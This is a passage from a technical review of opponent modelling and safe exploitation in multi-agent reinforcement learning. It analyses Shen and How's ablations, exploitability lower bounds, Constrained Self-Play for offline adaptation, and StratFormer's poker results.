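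The earlier rock-paper-scissors example helps to interpret these scores. If always playing paper is the oracle and uniform play is the ensemble reference, a mixture of the two gets a score of 1. The restricted Nash response that never plays scissors gets two thirds of the available gain at one third of the exploitability, so it scores 2/3 on each measure and 1.33 overall. The complete method's scores of 1.51 and 1.39 are similar, although scores from different games aren't strictly comparable. Mixing the two reference policies might also have scored above 1 on the robots, but Shen and How didn't test that.

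### What removing each term shows

The clearest result came from removing the ensemble term, which lowered robustness from 1.01 to −0.92 on the swimmer and from 0.79 to −0.60 on the ant, while adaptation improved a little. These runs kept the reinforcement term, so that term alone was not enough to keep the agent safe.

These scores are also well below the oracle's. An agent that trained against an unregularised model of the first exploiter was more exploitable than one that trained against the first exploiter itself, so overfitting to the opponent's true behaviour can't be the only cause. Another likely cause is that the model behaved badly in situations that the 5,000 recorded steps did not cover, and the ego-agent learned to rely on this. If so, the ensemble term may have helped mainly by giving the model competent behaviour in those situations, and any reasonable default might provide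 much of the same benefit, whether or not it is close to an equilibrium. A comparison with a different default, such as a single trained opponent, would help to show whether being close to an equilibrium matters.

Removing the imitation term removes all information about the first exploiter, and adaptation dropped to about zero (−0.16 and 0.06). This confirms that the complete method's adaptation came from the record, not from general practice during the extra training.

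The model without imitation and the ensemble reference both use the ensemble and not the record, yet on the swimmer they differ by 0.16 in adaptation and 0.31 in robustness. This gives a rough idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. Some of the difference may be real, since a single model replaces five policies and is also trained to beat the ego-agent. Even so, much smaller differences between methods shouldn't be given much weight.

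The effect of the reinforcement term depends on the robot. On the swimmer, the method scored slightly higher without it (1.59 compared with 1.51), but the difference is too small to be conclusive. On the ant, removing it reduced robustness from 0.79 to 0.25 and the overall score from 1.39 to 0.73. The second exploiter needed some time to find the weakness. Shen and How conjecture that the term lets the opponent model discover flaws in the ego-agent's policy during training, so the ego-agent can correct them before a real opponent finds them.

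That fits the rock-paper-scissors analysis, in which pulling the model towards equilibrium did not limit exploitability, but a model that responded to the ego-agent did. The swimmer result fits less well, because the ensemble term seems to have been enough there. The ego-agent's own ensemble or its randomised play may have protected it, or the second exploiter may have missed a weakness. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

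Shen and How also report the area between the two exploiters' reward curves, again scaled so that the ensemble reference scores 0 and the oracle 1. They take a lower value to mean less sensitivity to exploitation.

| Ego-agent trains against | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| First exploiter (oracle) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Opponent ensemble | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Complete opponent model | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Model without ensemble term | 1.23 | 1.07 |
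| Model without imitation term | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Model without reinforcement term | 0.25 | 0.58 |

They conclude from these figures that learning from the record makes the agent slightly more exploitable, as theory predicts. But the gap between the curves also widens when the first exploiter earns less, which is the purpose of adapting. On the swimmer, every figure in the table equals, to within rounding, 0.55 times the adaptation score plus 0.45 times the difference between 1 and the robustness score. An agent that adapts better therefore does worse on this measure, even if the second exploiter earns no more.

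The robustness scores are a more direct test. They contradict the conclusion on the swimmer, where the complete method scored 1.01 and the version without imitation scored 0.69, but support it on the ant (0.79 and 0.89). Whatever weights are used, the ant figures in the two tables don't fit together as the swimmer's do, so the areas may come from different stretches of training or one table may contain an error.

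### How far to trust the results

Shen and How chose the two loss weights by hand, based on the rewards against both test exploiters. They considered 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 for each weight, which allows up to 16 combinations per robot. They then scored the methods against the same exploiters. This favours the complete method over the references, which had no such weights to tune. It may also favour it over the reduced versions, because they don't mention tuning those separately.

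An agent facing a real competitor would also struggle to choose its weights this way. To compare 16 versions of itself, it would have to play each one against the competitor, which would take many more matches than the ten in the record. It couldn't rely on old weights either, since the best weight on imitation was 1 for the swimmer but 0.1 for the ant.

The small record is still an attractive feature of the method, but the adaptation uses a lot of simulated training. The scores cover steps 10 million to 20 million on the swimmer and 10 million to 35 million on the ant. The swimmer's stretch is 2,000 times as long as the record and twice as long as the initial ensemble training, which took 5 million steps (10,000 episodes). The ant's is 5,000 times as long as the record and five times as long as the initial training. These ratios are rough because the paper doesn't specify which agents' steps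 it counts. Still, an agent could not adapt this way in the middle of a match, and an opponent that kept learning might have changed its play by the time the agent finished.

The paper doesn't explain why the scores leave out the curves before step 10 million. A good reason would be that the second exploiter needs time to learn, so its early rewards are poor evidence of exploitability. But Shen and How require safety throughout adaptation, and the opponent model starts as a random policy, so an early dip in the ego-agent's robustness is quite possible. If the step count starts with adaptation, the scores would not reflect that dip.

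The paper mentions no repeated runs or random seeds and gives no error bars. This matters because the same training procedure can produce agents that differ greatly in robustness. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained five agents with different seeds in each setting and attacked each agent with three separately trained adversaries. In Laser Tag, a grid game where two players score by hitting each other with a light beam, some self-play agents were robust and others were easy to beat. An experiment with one agent and one adversary could have tested either kind.

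The drop in robustness without the ensemble term is probably too large to be chance, especially since it appeared on both robots. The benefit of the reinforcement term is much less certain because the evidence for it comes mainly from one comparison on the ant. No independent replication appears to exist, and the method's only other known use is in Shen's doctoral thesis.

### Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

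Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a simulated ant, so the second exploiter gives only a lower bound. For any exploiter $\tau_e$ trained against the ego-agent's policy $\sigma$,

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)\;\ge\;v-u(\sigma,\tau_e).$$

How close the two sides are depends on how well the exploiter has learned.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained exploiters with a combination of search and reinforcement learning. In games small enough to solve, their estimate of exploitability converged to the true value. In large games, the method learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including one trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play algorithm for board games. Those games had no exact figure for comparison, so the estimates could have been too low.

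The formula also needs the game value $v$, which is usually unknown in robot control. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, work with continuous games such as racing and use a measure that avoids it. They ask how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, and add the two amounts:

$$\Bigl[\max_{\sigma'}u(\sigma',\tau)-u(\sigma,\tau)\Bigr]+\Bigl[u(\sigma,\tau)-\min_{\tau'}u(\sigma,\tau')\Bigr]=\max_{\sigma'}u(\sigma',\tau)-\min_{\tau'}u(\sigma,\tau').$$

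The current payoff cancels, leaving the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. But a researcher has to train an exploiter for each side and learns only the total, so a high figure could be due to either player.

Shen and How avoid the problem differently, by comparing ego-agents with each other. The game value is the same for all of them, so it cancels when one agent's figure is subtracted from another's. But each figure is only a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds can be too large, too small or have the wrong sign. If the second exploiter learned better against one agent than another, the less exploitable agent could get the worse score.

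*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) shows how the exploiter's strength can affect a comparison between agents. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of conquest, and in the no-press version the players can't talk to each other. The paper reports results for each agent against a quick exploiter, which used only a few samples of the agent's play, and against the best exploiter found. Two agents trained by repeated best responses were less exploitable under the quick attack than an agent trained to imitate human play, but this advantage was less clear against the best exploiters.

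SearchBot, the program in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), was hard to attack directly. To estimate how exploitable it was, the researchers trained a network to imitate SearchBot's games against itself, then trained an exploiter against this clone. They expected the clone to be easier to exploit than SearchBot, so the exploiter's reward was a likely upper limit on what a similar exploiter would earn from SearchBot. It wasn't an upper limit on SearchBot's exploitability, since a better exploiter might earn more from either.

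### Making the attack harder

A researcher can raise the lower bound by trying more attacks and keeping the most successful one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this in games with thousands of agents, fixing every agent but one to the policy under test. It trains the remaining agent in three ways: with a simple policy-gradient algorithm, with PPO, and by looking one step ahead with a learned value function. Each attempt gets 50,000 practice episodes, and the best of the three gives the estimate. The paper still describes this estimate as a lower bound. It measures what one agent could gain by deviating, which in a game with that many players doesn't limit how much the others could lose.

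Training an adversary for longer can also help, but not always. Czempin and Gleave trained their Laser Tag agents for 25 million steps and their adversaries for 50 million. The adversaries started winning after fewer than 15 million steps on average, but got worse after about 20 million. A researcher who tested only the final adversaries would have underestimated how exploitable the agents were.

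A failed attack can also be misleading. In Simple Push, a defender who knows which of two landmarks is the target tries to stay near it, while an opponent who doesn't know tries to keep the defender away. Czempin and Gleave's attack found no adversarial policy in the ordinary game. It succeeded once they added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 symbols, even though the symbols had no direct effect on movement or the score. With the channel, an adversary playing as the defender earned almost twice as much as an ordinary self-play defender, but one playing as the opponent needed about 20 million steps just to match self-play.

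Czempin and Gleave attribute the channel's effect to agents having more to observe and do, which gives an adversary more ways to confuse them. That might also help explain why the reinforcement term mattered on the ant but not on the swimmer, if the ant's body gave the second exploiter more options. This is a guess based on only two robots.

By these standards, Shen and How's second exploiter is a fairly limited test. It starts as a copy of the first exploiter, which saves time but may keep it close to tactics that the ego-agent is learning to counter. It also trains while the ego-agent is still adapting. That is appropriate for testing safety during adaptation, but the experiment doesn't include a new attack on the finished policy. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier attempt to harden an agent by training it against one adversary. The agent learned to resist that adversary but lost to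 a new one produced by repeating the same attack. A stronger test for the robots would freeze the adapted ego-agent and train several new exploiters from scratch, with different seeds and algorithms.

### Putting an adapting opponent into training

If trained exploiters can find weaknesses, it makes sense to use them during training as well as afterwards, as the reinforcement term does in Shen and How's method. *Converging to Unexploitable Policies in Continuous Control Adversarial Games* (Goldstein and Brown, 2022) applies a similar idea to fictitious self-play, which can converge slowly when two simulated bodies compete.

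Their algorithm, AdaptFSP, trains each new best response against the usual mixture of the opponent's past strategies and against a second learning agent, which adapts to that best response. A strategy that beats the mixture but has an obvious weakness will therefore start losing during training. This resembles the restricted Nash response, whose opponent follows a model some of the time and otherwise plays freely. But AdaptFSP is meant to find a policy that nobody can exploit, whereas Shen and How want an agent that departs from such a policy to take advantage of a particular opponent.

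*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses learned best responses to estimate exploitability in games with continuous actions, then adjusts the players' strategies to reduce the estimate. As with AdaptFSP, the aim is an equilibrium. Both methods depend on the quality of the learned opponents, because training gives players no incentive to fix a weakness that those opponents miss.

Goldstein and Brown report that AdaptFSP reached lower exploitability sooner than ordinary fictitious self-play in four settings: random matrix games, Leduc hold'em, a soccer environment and a physical contest called Thou Shall Not Pass. The first two are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so they are a useful check on results from the other two. Shen and How's method has no comparable test. Running it on Leduc hold'em would show how much exploitability the ensemble and reinforcement terms prevent.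 It would also show how close the adapted agent comes to the best possible trade-off, which can be computed there using the restricted Nash response.

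## Preparing for an opponent from recorded games alone

Before a cup final, a football team can study recordings of its rival's matches but can't practise against the rival. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) call this problem offline policy adaptation in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*. The ego-agent has a simulator of the game and a fixed set of recordings of its opponent, but it can't play the opponent until the real match. The opponent's policy is unknown and does not change.

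Shen and How's robots similarly adapted from ten recorded episodes. Their opponent model relied on a robust ensemble in situations the recordings didn't cover. Wu and colleagues instead assume that in those situations the opponent will do whatever hurts the ego-agent most.

### Weaknesses that exist only in the model

The obvious approach, which Wu and colleagues call BC-First, is to fit a model of the opponent by behaviour cloning and then train a best response to it. The data doesn't constrain the model in situations that don't appear in the recordings, so its predictions there depend on how the network happens to generalise.

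The recordings only show the opponent in situations that earlier rivals led it into, and a new policy will lead it into others. This mismatch between the data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. Training the ego-agent makes it worse, because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the reward. If the opponent model defends badly in some unrecorded position, the ego-agent learns to steer the game there, whether or not the real opponent has that weakness. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that small errors can also compound during an episode.

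Wu and colleagues prove that a model of the opponent is guaranteed to predict the ego-agent's payoff correctly, whatever the rewards, only if it matches the opponent in every state the ego-agent would reach against that opponent. The ego-agent can meet this condition by staying in situations that the recorded games cover. Standard offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without a simulator, takes a similar approach. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual technique, pessimism, which subtracts from an action's estimated value a penalty proportional to the estimate's uncertainty. Its drawback is that the agent avoids situations with little recorded data even when they are valuable.

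An agent with a simulator can be less cautious, because it can explore unrecorded situations freely and only the opponent's actions in them are unknown.

### The worst opponent that fits the recordings

Wu and colleagues call an opponent policy consistent with the recordings $\mathcal D$ if it gives every recorded action the same probability as the real opponent does in that state. Let $C(\mathcal D)$ be the set of all consistent policies. Their objective, conservative offline adaptation, is

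$$\max_{\sigma}\;\min_{\tau'\in C(\mathcal D)}u(\sigma,\tau').$$

They define an optimal risk-free adaptation policy as any $\sigma$ that solves this. The real opponent is in $C(\mathcal D)$, so the ego-agent's expected payoff against it can't be lower than the worst case the ego-agent prepared for.

Suppose the ego-agent can play rock-paper-scissors at either of two tables. A win or loss counts 1 point at the small table and 2 at the large one. All the recordings are from the small table, where the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Assume there are enough recordings to make these frequencies exact.

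A cloned model may well predict the same habits at the large table. BC-First would then go there and always play paper, for a predicted 0.5 points a round. If the real opponent plays scissors when the stakes are higher, the ego-agent loses 2 points every round.

Under the conservative objective, the opponent could play anything at the large table, so the ego-agent can guarantee at most 0 there, by playing uniformly. At the small table, always playing paper earns 0.25 against every consistent opponent. The ego-agent therefore chooses the small table.

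Now suppose the opponent must also give the ego-agent 0.4 points a round whenever the ego-agent picks the large table. The guarantee there rises to 0.4, so the ego-agent should move to the large table and play uniformly, even though it has no recordings of play there. Wu and colleagues call this a risk-free deviation. A method limited to the recorded situations would miss it.

Being "risk-free" is a much weaker property than being safe in the sense of limiting the worst-case loss to any opponent. Without the extra payment, the risk-free policy at the small table always plays paper and has an exploitability of 1. The objective protects the ego-agent from gaps in the recordings, but not from an opponent who drops a recorded habit.

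### Constrained Self-Play

In a large game, a program can't search through every consistent policy. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Self-Play (CSP), trains a single opponent model to be as harmful as possible while still imitating the recordings:

1. Create an ego-agent policy and an opponent model.
2. Let them play each other in the simulator.
3. Update the ego-agent to earn more reward, using a multi-agent version of PPO.
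4. Play again, then draw a random batch of recorded decisions and update the opponent model.
5. Repeat from step 2 until training converges, then use the ego-agent's policy in the real match.

In step 4, the opponent model $\hat\tau$ moves to reduce

$$u(\sigma,\hat\tau)-C_{\text{BC}}\,\mathbb E_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\hat\tau(a\mid o)\right].$$

The first term is the ego-agent's payoff, and the second is the behaviour-cloning penalty, with weight $C_{\text{BC}}$. In recorded situations, the penalty holds the model to the opponent's known behaviour. Elsewhere it has no direct effect, so the model learns to beat the ego-agent. With $C_{\text{BC}}=0$, the algorithm becomes ordinary self-play.

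The theory replaces exact consistency with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may be at most $\delta$ between the real opponent and the model in every recorded state. Let $w(\sigma)$ be the worst payoff of $\sigma$ against any exactly consistent opponent, $\sigma^*$ an optimal risk-free policy and $\tilde\sigma$ the solution under the relaxed limit. The theorem states that

$$w(\sigma^*)\;\ge\;w(\tilde\sigma)\;\ge\;w(\sigma^*)-R\sqrt{2\delta}\left(1+\frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

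where $R$ is the largest possible size of the ego-agent's total reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the model matches the opponent perfectly in recorded states, $\delta$ is 0 and the gap disappears.

The theorem applies to two-player games in which both players see the full state and the opponent is fixed. It assumes that training has converged to a solution of the relaxed problem, but does not show that CSP's alternating updates will reach one.

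The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Wu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ everywhere except in the maze. Suppose the real opponent splits evenly between two actions and the model gives one of them 57%, so that $\delta$ is about 0.01. The bound on the shortfall is then about $28R$, although no two payoffs can differ by more than $2R$. The proof also appears to treat a discounted sum over the whole episode as an average. If so, the correct bound would be even larger.

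Exact consistency is also a strong assumption, since a few recorded actions don't reveal a randomized policy's action probabilities. If observed frequencies are used in place of the true probabilities, the objective matches the 2009 data-biased response that treated a single observation as fully reliable and overfitted in poker. CSP's penalty is less strict, because situations that are rare in the data have little weight in it.

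### The maze

Wu and colleagues first demonstrate the method in a maze. The ego-agent can run to exits worth 1, 16 or 256 points, and its opponent to exits worth 4 or 64, with the more valuable exits further away. Whoever reaches an exit first wins its value, and the other player loses the same amount.

In the first case, the opponent heads for 4 if it sees the ego-agent going for 16, heads for 64 if it sees the ego-agent going for 256, and otherwise stays put. In every recorded game its rival went for 256, so the recordings only show the opponent going to 64. BC-First's model of the opponent therefore always goes to 64. BC-First responds by going for 16, which earns 16 against the model but −4 against the real opponent. CSP goes for the exit worth 1 and earns 1, the best possible result against this opponent. Copying the recorded rival's play would have earned −64.

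In the second case, the opponent always runs to 64, and the recordings include games in which its rival went for 16. CSP now goes for 16 and wins it, while ordinary self-play still settles for 1. The settings were the same in both cases, so the recordings caused the change in CSP's behaviour.

### Predator-prey, robots and football

In the predator-prey game, three pursuers chase a faster agent around two obstacles. The ego-agent controlled either the pursuers or the prey, and a pre-trained opponent controlled the other side. Wu and colleagues used 10 or 100 recorded episodes of the opponent playing against random play, or 100 episodes of it playing against a well-trained rival. The table shows average rewards against the real opponent. The oracle trained directly against that opponent.

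| Method | As prey: 10 random | As prey: 100 random | As prey: 100 skilled | As pursuers: 10 random | As pursuers: 100 random | As pursuers: 100 skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | −16.7 | −17.5 | −17.1 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| BC-First | −29.8 | −21.8 | −18.5 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Self-play, no recordings | −17.6 | −17.6 | −17.6 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Oracle | −16.0 | −16.0 | −16.0 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

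BC-First did worse than self-play in every column, so the ego-agent would have done better to ignore the recordings than to rely on a model cloned from them. CSP came close to the oracle, but as prey it improved on self-play by less than the error margin on the self-play result. There was little to gain from adapting in that role, and CSP mainly avoided BC-First's losses.

The other tests used five recorded episodes per opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, a simulated humanoid tries to run past a blocker. The football tests used short scenarios from Google Football, a soccer simulator. In these scenarios, an attacking team wins by scoring and a defending team wins by preventing a goal. The table gives the win percentage, averaged across four blockers in You Shall Not Pass or five opponents in football.

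| Ego-agent's task | CSP | BC-First | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run past the blocker | 77.5 | 63.5 | 56.3 |
| Football, three against one: defend | 60.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 |
| Football, three against one: attack | 82.8 | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| Football, run, pass and shoot: defend | 59.0 | 47.0 | 46.2 |
| Football, counter-attack: defend | 83.6 | 58.8 | 42.8 |

CSP had the highest win rate against 17 of the 20 football opponents and tied for the highest against another. BC-First had a higher average win rate than self-play, but a lower one against seven of the 20.

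In one football run, with the ego-agent attacking in three against one, BC-First overfitted to its opponent model. It quickly learned to beat the model but did much worse against the real opponent. CSP won less often in training, because training also kept removing its model's weaknesses, but it improved steadily against both the model and the real opponent. Across the football scenarios, BC-First generally did worse in the real test than in training, while CSP did better on average, as expected of an agent prepared for a worst case. An undertrained model doesn't explain BC-First's failure, since Wu and colleagues gave the model the same network structure as the real opponent and trained it until cloning had converged.

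The humanoid experiments show what the adversarial part of the model contributes. In the recordings, the runner usually detours along the upper side and the blocker moves up to stop it. When CSP's runner tried the lower side, CSP's model of the blocker learned to defend there too, which the recordings never showed. The runner therefore had to become good enough to pass a blocker that covered both sides. The real blocker could only defend the upper side, and the runner beat it consistently.

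Wu and colleagues also report that CSP beat the restricted Nash response in predator-prey for each set of recordings and every pin probability they tried. That fits the poker finding that a single level of trust in the model is too crude when the data is patchy. But they describe the opponent in the restricted Nash response as playing an equilibrium strategy when it doesn't follow the model, whereas in the original 2007 version it is free to respond to the ego-agent. If they used a fixed equilibrium strategy, their comparison understates how well the original method performs.

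### Adversarial play compared with a robust reference

Shen and How's ensemble term pulls the whole model towards robust play, even where recordings are plentiful, whereas CSP leaves the recorded behaviour unchanged. In unrecorded situations, a robust reference gives the model competent behaviour, but the reference stays fixed whatever the ego-agent does, so the ego-agent can still come to rely on the reference's particular habits. CSP's model adjusts to exploit that reliance, if reinforcement learning finds it.

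Without the ensemble term, Shen and How's loss has only the imitation and reinforcement terms, which makes their method essentially the same as CSP. On their robots, this version was more exploitable than an agent trained directly against the opponent.

This is consistent with the CSP results, because Wu and colleagues measured performance only against the recorded opponent. They did not train an exploiter against the ego-agent, which is the test the robot version failed. The training algorithms differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason not to treat CSP's strong win rates as evidence of low exploitability.

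The ego-agent itself can also fall back on a reference policy. In *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent returns to a fixed anchor policy where it has too little recorded data on the opponent.

### What caution costs

The maze also shows how the worst-case objective can waste useful evidence. Suppose the ego-agent faces the reckless opponent from the second case but has only the recordings from the first. The recordings fit both opponents equally well, so CSP goes for 1, while BC-First goes for 16 and gets it. CSP scores 5 points more than BC-First against the crafty opponent (1 instead of −4) and 15 points less against the reckless one (1 instead of 16). If these are the only two possibilities, CSP does better on average only when the crafty opponent is more than 75% likely, but the worst-case objective doesn't take such probabilities into account.

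The set of consistent opponents can also include implausible ones, such as a beginner who plays perfectly in every position the recordings miss. Even a thousand examples of a habit in similar positions don't formally limit what the opponent may do in the next one. In robot control, the same state almost never recurs, so a literal reading of consistency would leave the model nearly unconstrained everywhere. CSP avoids this because its network generalizes recorded habits to nearby states, but the theorem doesn't describe how far it generalizes them.

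$C_{\text{BC}}$ controls the balance between imitation and caution. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.003 in predator-prey, 0.1 for the humanoids, 5 in football and 10 in the maze. As with Shen and How's weights, there is no obvious way to choose it before the real match. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case preparation may not always be necessary, because real participants aren't fully rational. They suggest training several risk-free policies for different types of opponent and choosing between them during play. They note that in cooperative games, the worst case is a partner who refuses to help in any unrecorded situation, so the agent has little reason to try anything new.

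### Recordings that mislead

The recordings discussed so far are incomplete but accurate. Poker recordings can also be biased, because a player who folds doesn't show their cards. Ganzfried notes that we therefore can't just count an opponent's actions at each decision, as we could if all information were public.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) shows that more recordings don't help when folded cards stay hidden. Suppose an opponent facing a bet folds 20% of strong hands and 60% of weak ones, and always shows its cards after calling. The recordings then include its cards only for hands it called, so a model fitted to those hands predicts that it never folds, and more data only increases the model's confidence in that wrong prediction. CSP would keep its model closest to this misleading data where the data looked most plentiful, though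 its theory excludes such games by assuming that both players see everything.

If strong and weak hands are equally common, an opponent who folds 20% of strong hands and 60% of weak ones folds 40% of the time overall. An opponent with those two rates swapped would produce the same public record but might call for a different response. Guo's remedy is to probe the opponent by playing some hands so that they reach a showdown unless the opponent folds. Because the agent knows how often each type of hand is dealt, it can then infer which hands the opponent folded. If strong hands make up half of all deals and the agent sees strong calls in 40% of deals, the opponent must have folded strong hands in the other 10%. Each probe stays within a fixed worst-case loss.

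In a million-hand test against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, this raised the gain that the agent could certify from 0.485 with public actions alone to 0.692. However, the agent can collect this evidence only by playing the opponent, so it has none before a first match.

### Learning without a simulator

The problem is harder when the agent also lacks a simulator, because it must learn from the data both how the game works and how the opponent plays. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) notes that recent benchmarks applied single-agent methods directly to such data, and that maximising reward against the opponents in a dataset leads to overfitting. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, 2026) adds that the data may cover so little of the game that it is generally infeasible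 even to check whether a proposed solution is an equilibrium. Nguyen's method estimates uncertainty about the game and favours strategies from which players would probably gain little by switching.

Other recent work replaces pessimism with limits on how far the learned policies can move. *Constrained Exploitability Descent* (2025) finds an equilibrium policy for one player in several small games when the data covers everything evenly, and can still improve on the recorded policy when coverage is uneven. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that penalising distance from a fixed reference policy can stabilise learning without a pessimistic penalty. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) gives a self-play algorithm that also uses a reference policy. Both players start at the reference, and each update pulls them partly back towards it.

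These methods look for equilibria, so they address robustness and don't try to exploit a particular opponent. *Offline Opponent Modeling with Truncated Q-driven Instant Policy Refinement* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to adapt to particular opponents, using recordings in which the agent's own side may have played badly. The agent learns to estimate the reward from each action over a limited number of future steps, given what it knows about the opponent. During play, it uses these estimates to decide whether to override the policy it learned from the recordings. This refinement improved several existing methods in four competitive environments. It corrects for poor recorded play but does not limit how much the agent can lose against an opponent who behaves differently from those in the data.

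## Learning to adapt by training on many opponents

Most of the methods described so far run a solver or a long training process for each new opponent. That is too slow for an agent that first meets its opponent at the start of a match. Such an agent can instead do all its training in advance, against many different opponents. Its neural network's weights then stay fixed, but it still plays differently against different opponents because the network takes a record of the current match as one of its inputs.

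In the simplest version, let $h_t$ be the record of the match before hand $t$, and let $P$ be the distribution from which the training opponents come. The agent learns the network weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t),\tau\bigr)\right].$$

When the record is empty, the agent has to play a strategy that works reasonably well against the whole of $P$. As the record grows, some training opponents become unlikely, and the agent shifts towards strategies that beat the rest. The objective does not include opponents outside $P$, so an agent could maximise it and still lose heavily to one of them.

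### Two earlier approaches

*L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy to be easy to retrain. The agent plays a few games against a new opponent, then updates its weights in three gradient steps. Training looks for the starting weights that give the highest reward after those steps. The method also generates its own practice opponents, training some to be hard to exploit even after the agent has adapted and others to differ from the opponents already in the pool.

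In Leduc hold'em, the adapted agent averaged +1.34 against an opponent who always calls and −0.03 (± 0.14) against an approximate equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the starting policy settled near uniform play. After three gradient steps against an opponent who always played rock, the policy always played paper, which has an exploitability of 1.

In *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents*, Fu and colleagues (2022) let the agent switch between adapting to its opponent and playing a fixed conservative policy. Before the match, the agent learns a compact numerical description of opponents' policies and a single greedy policy that responds to any description it is given. During the match, it updates its belief about the current opponent's description. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses between the greedy policy and the conservative one.

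The aim is to keep regret low. Fu and colleagues define regret as the shortfall from the best single policy in hindsight. Over many episodes, such a bandit algorithm earns nearly as much reward as the better of its two policies would have. If the conservative policy is close to an equilibrium, this protects the agent in the long run. But the agent may lose some episodes with the greedy policy before the algorithm mostly stops choosing it.

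### StratFormer

In StratFormer, which Caen and colleagues built for Leduc hold'em, a single network learns both to recognise the opponent and to respond, without such a switch. The network is a transformer, which processes a sequence and can draw on any earlier part of it. Each item in the sequence uses 25 numbers to describe one decision by either player. Nine cover the cards and bets that the agent can see, and one marks whose turn it is. The other 15 show how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far, measured overall, in each of the two betting rounds, when facing a raise, and when not facing one.

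The network has two outputs, known as heads. The policy head gives the agent's own probabilities of folding, calling and raising, and the other head predicts the opponent's next action. Learning to make this prediction helps the part of the network shared by both heads learn differences between opponents, although the policy head doesn't receive the prediction itself.

Training has three stages:

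1. The network imitates a nearly exact equilibrium strategy until it agrees with it on 96% of actions.
2. The agent plays the equilibrium strategy, with 15% random actions, against a population of 50 training opponents. The prediction head learns from these games.
3. The agent plays its own policy, in runs of 250 hands against one opponent at a time, and the policy head learns to exploit. One run in ten is against the equilibrium strategy.

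In the third stage, the program computes the best response to the current opponent and trains the policy head to imitate a mixture of that and equilibrium play. Writing $\text{CE}(p,q)=-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$ for the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly $q$ matches a target $p$, the policy loss is

$$\lambda\,\text{CE}(\pi_{\text{eq}},\pi_\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(\pi_{\text{BR}},\pi_\theta).$$

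The weight $\lambda$ on equilibrium play falls as the opponent's exploitability $\varepsilon$ rises:

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=0.35\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right).$$

An opponent with an exploitability of 0.15 gets a weight of $0.35\times(1-0.375)=0.22$. At an exploitability of 0.46, the expression in brackets would be negative, so the weight is 0. Even an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy gets a weight of only 0.35.

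For a known opponent, StratFormer's loss is lowest when the network plays $\lambda\pi_{\text{eq}}+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{BR}}$ at each decision, apart from a slight smoothing of the targets. This is close to the plain mixing that did worse than the restricted Nash response in rock-paper-scissors. In that game, a strategy that played paper 78% of the time and uniformly otherwise would have an exploitability of 0.78. For any opponent with an exploitability of 0.40 or more, StratFormer's target is a best response.

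The weight depends on how weak the opponent is, whereas the 2009 data-biased response based its weight on how much the agent had observed. StratFormer is still somewhat cautious at first, because it can't identify which training opponent it is facing on the first hand and so learns an average of the targets for all of them. As evidence comes in, the average narrows to the opponents that fit it.

Caen and colleagues made their opponents by distorting the equilibrium strategy. Wherever that strategy mixes between actions, they shifted the probabilities in one direction, such as towards raising for a "maniac" or away from folding for an "over-caller", and added random noise. They created mild and strong versions of six styles, giving 12 test opponents.

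The table shows winnings in big blinds per hand over three trials of 3,000 hands each. StratFormer and the equilibrium strategy played the same deals. The second column shows how much weight equilibrium play would get in training against an equally exploitable opponent.

| Opponent (exploitability) | Weight $\lambda$ | StratFormer | Equilibrium strategy | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
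| Equilibrium (0.00) | 0.35 | −0.086 | −0.037 | −0.050 | not given |
| Passive, mild (0.15) | 0.22 | −0.016 | +0.041 | −0.058 | 0.050 |
| Over-caller, mild (0.23) | 0.15 | −0.165 | +0.006 | −0.171 | 0.025 |
| Loose-aggressive, mild (0.25) | 0.13 | +0.008 | +0.028 | −0.020 | 0.050 |
| Tight-passive, mild (0.33) | 0.06 | +0.085 | +0.014 | +0.071 | 0.026 |
| Passive, strong (0.33) | 0.06 | +0.117 | −0.022 | +0.139 | 0.011 |
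| Nit, mild (0.34) | 0.05 | −0.050 | −0.030 | −0.021 | 0.025 |
| Maniac, mild (0.46) | 0 | +0.131 | −0.042 | +0.173 | 0.031 |
| Nit, strong (0.48) | 0 | +0.082 | −0.002 | +0.084 | 0.045 |
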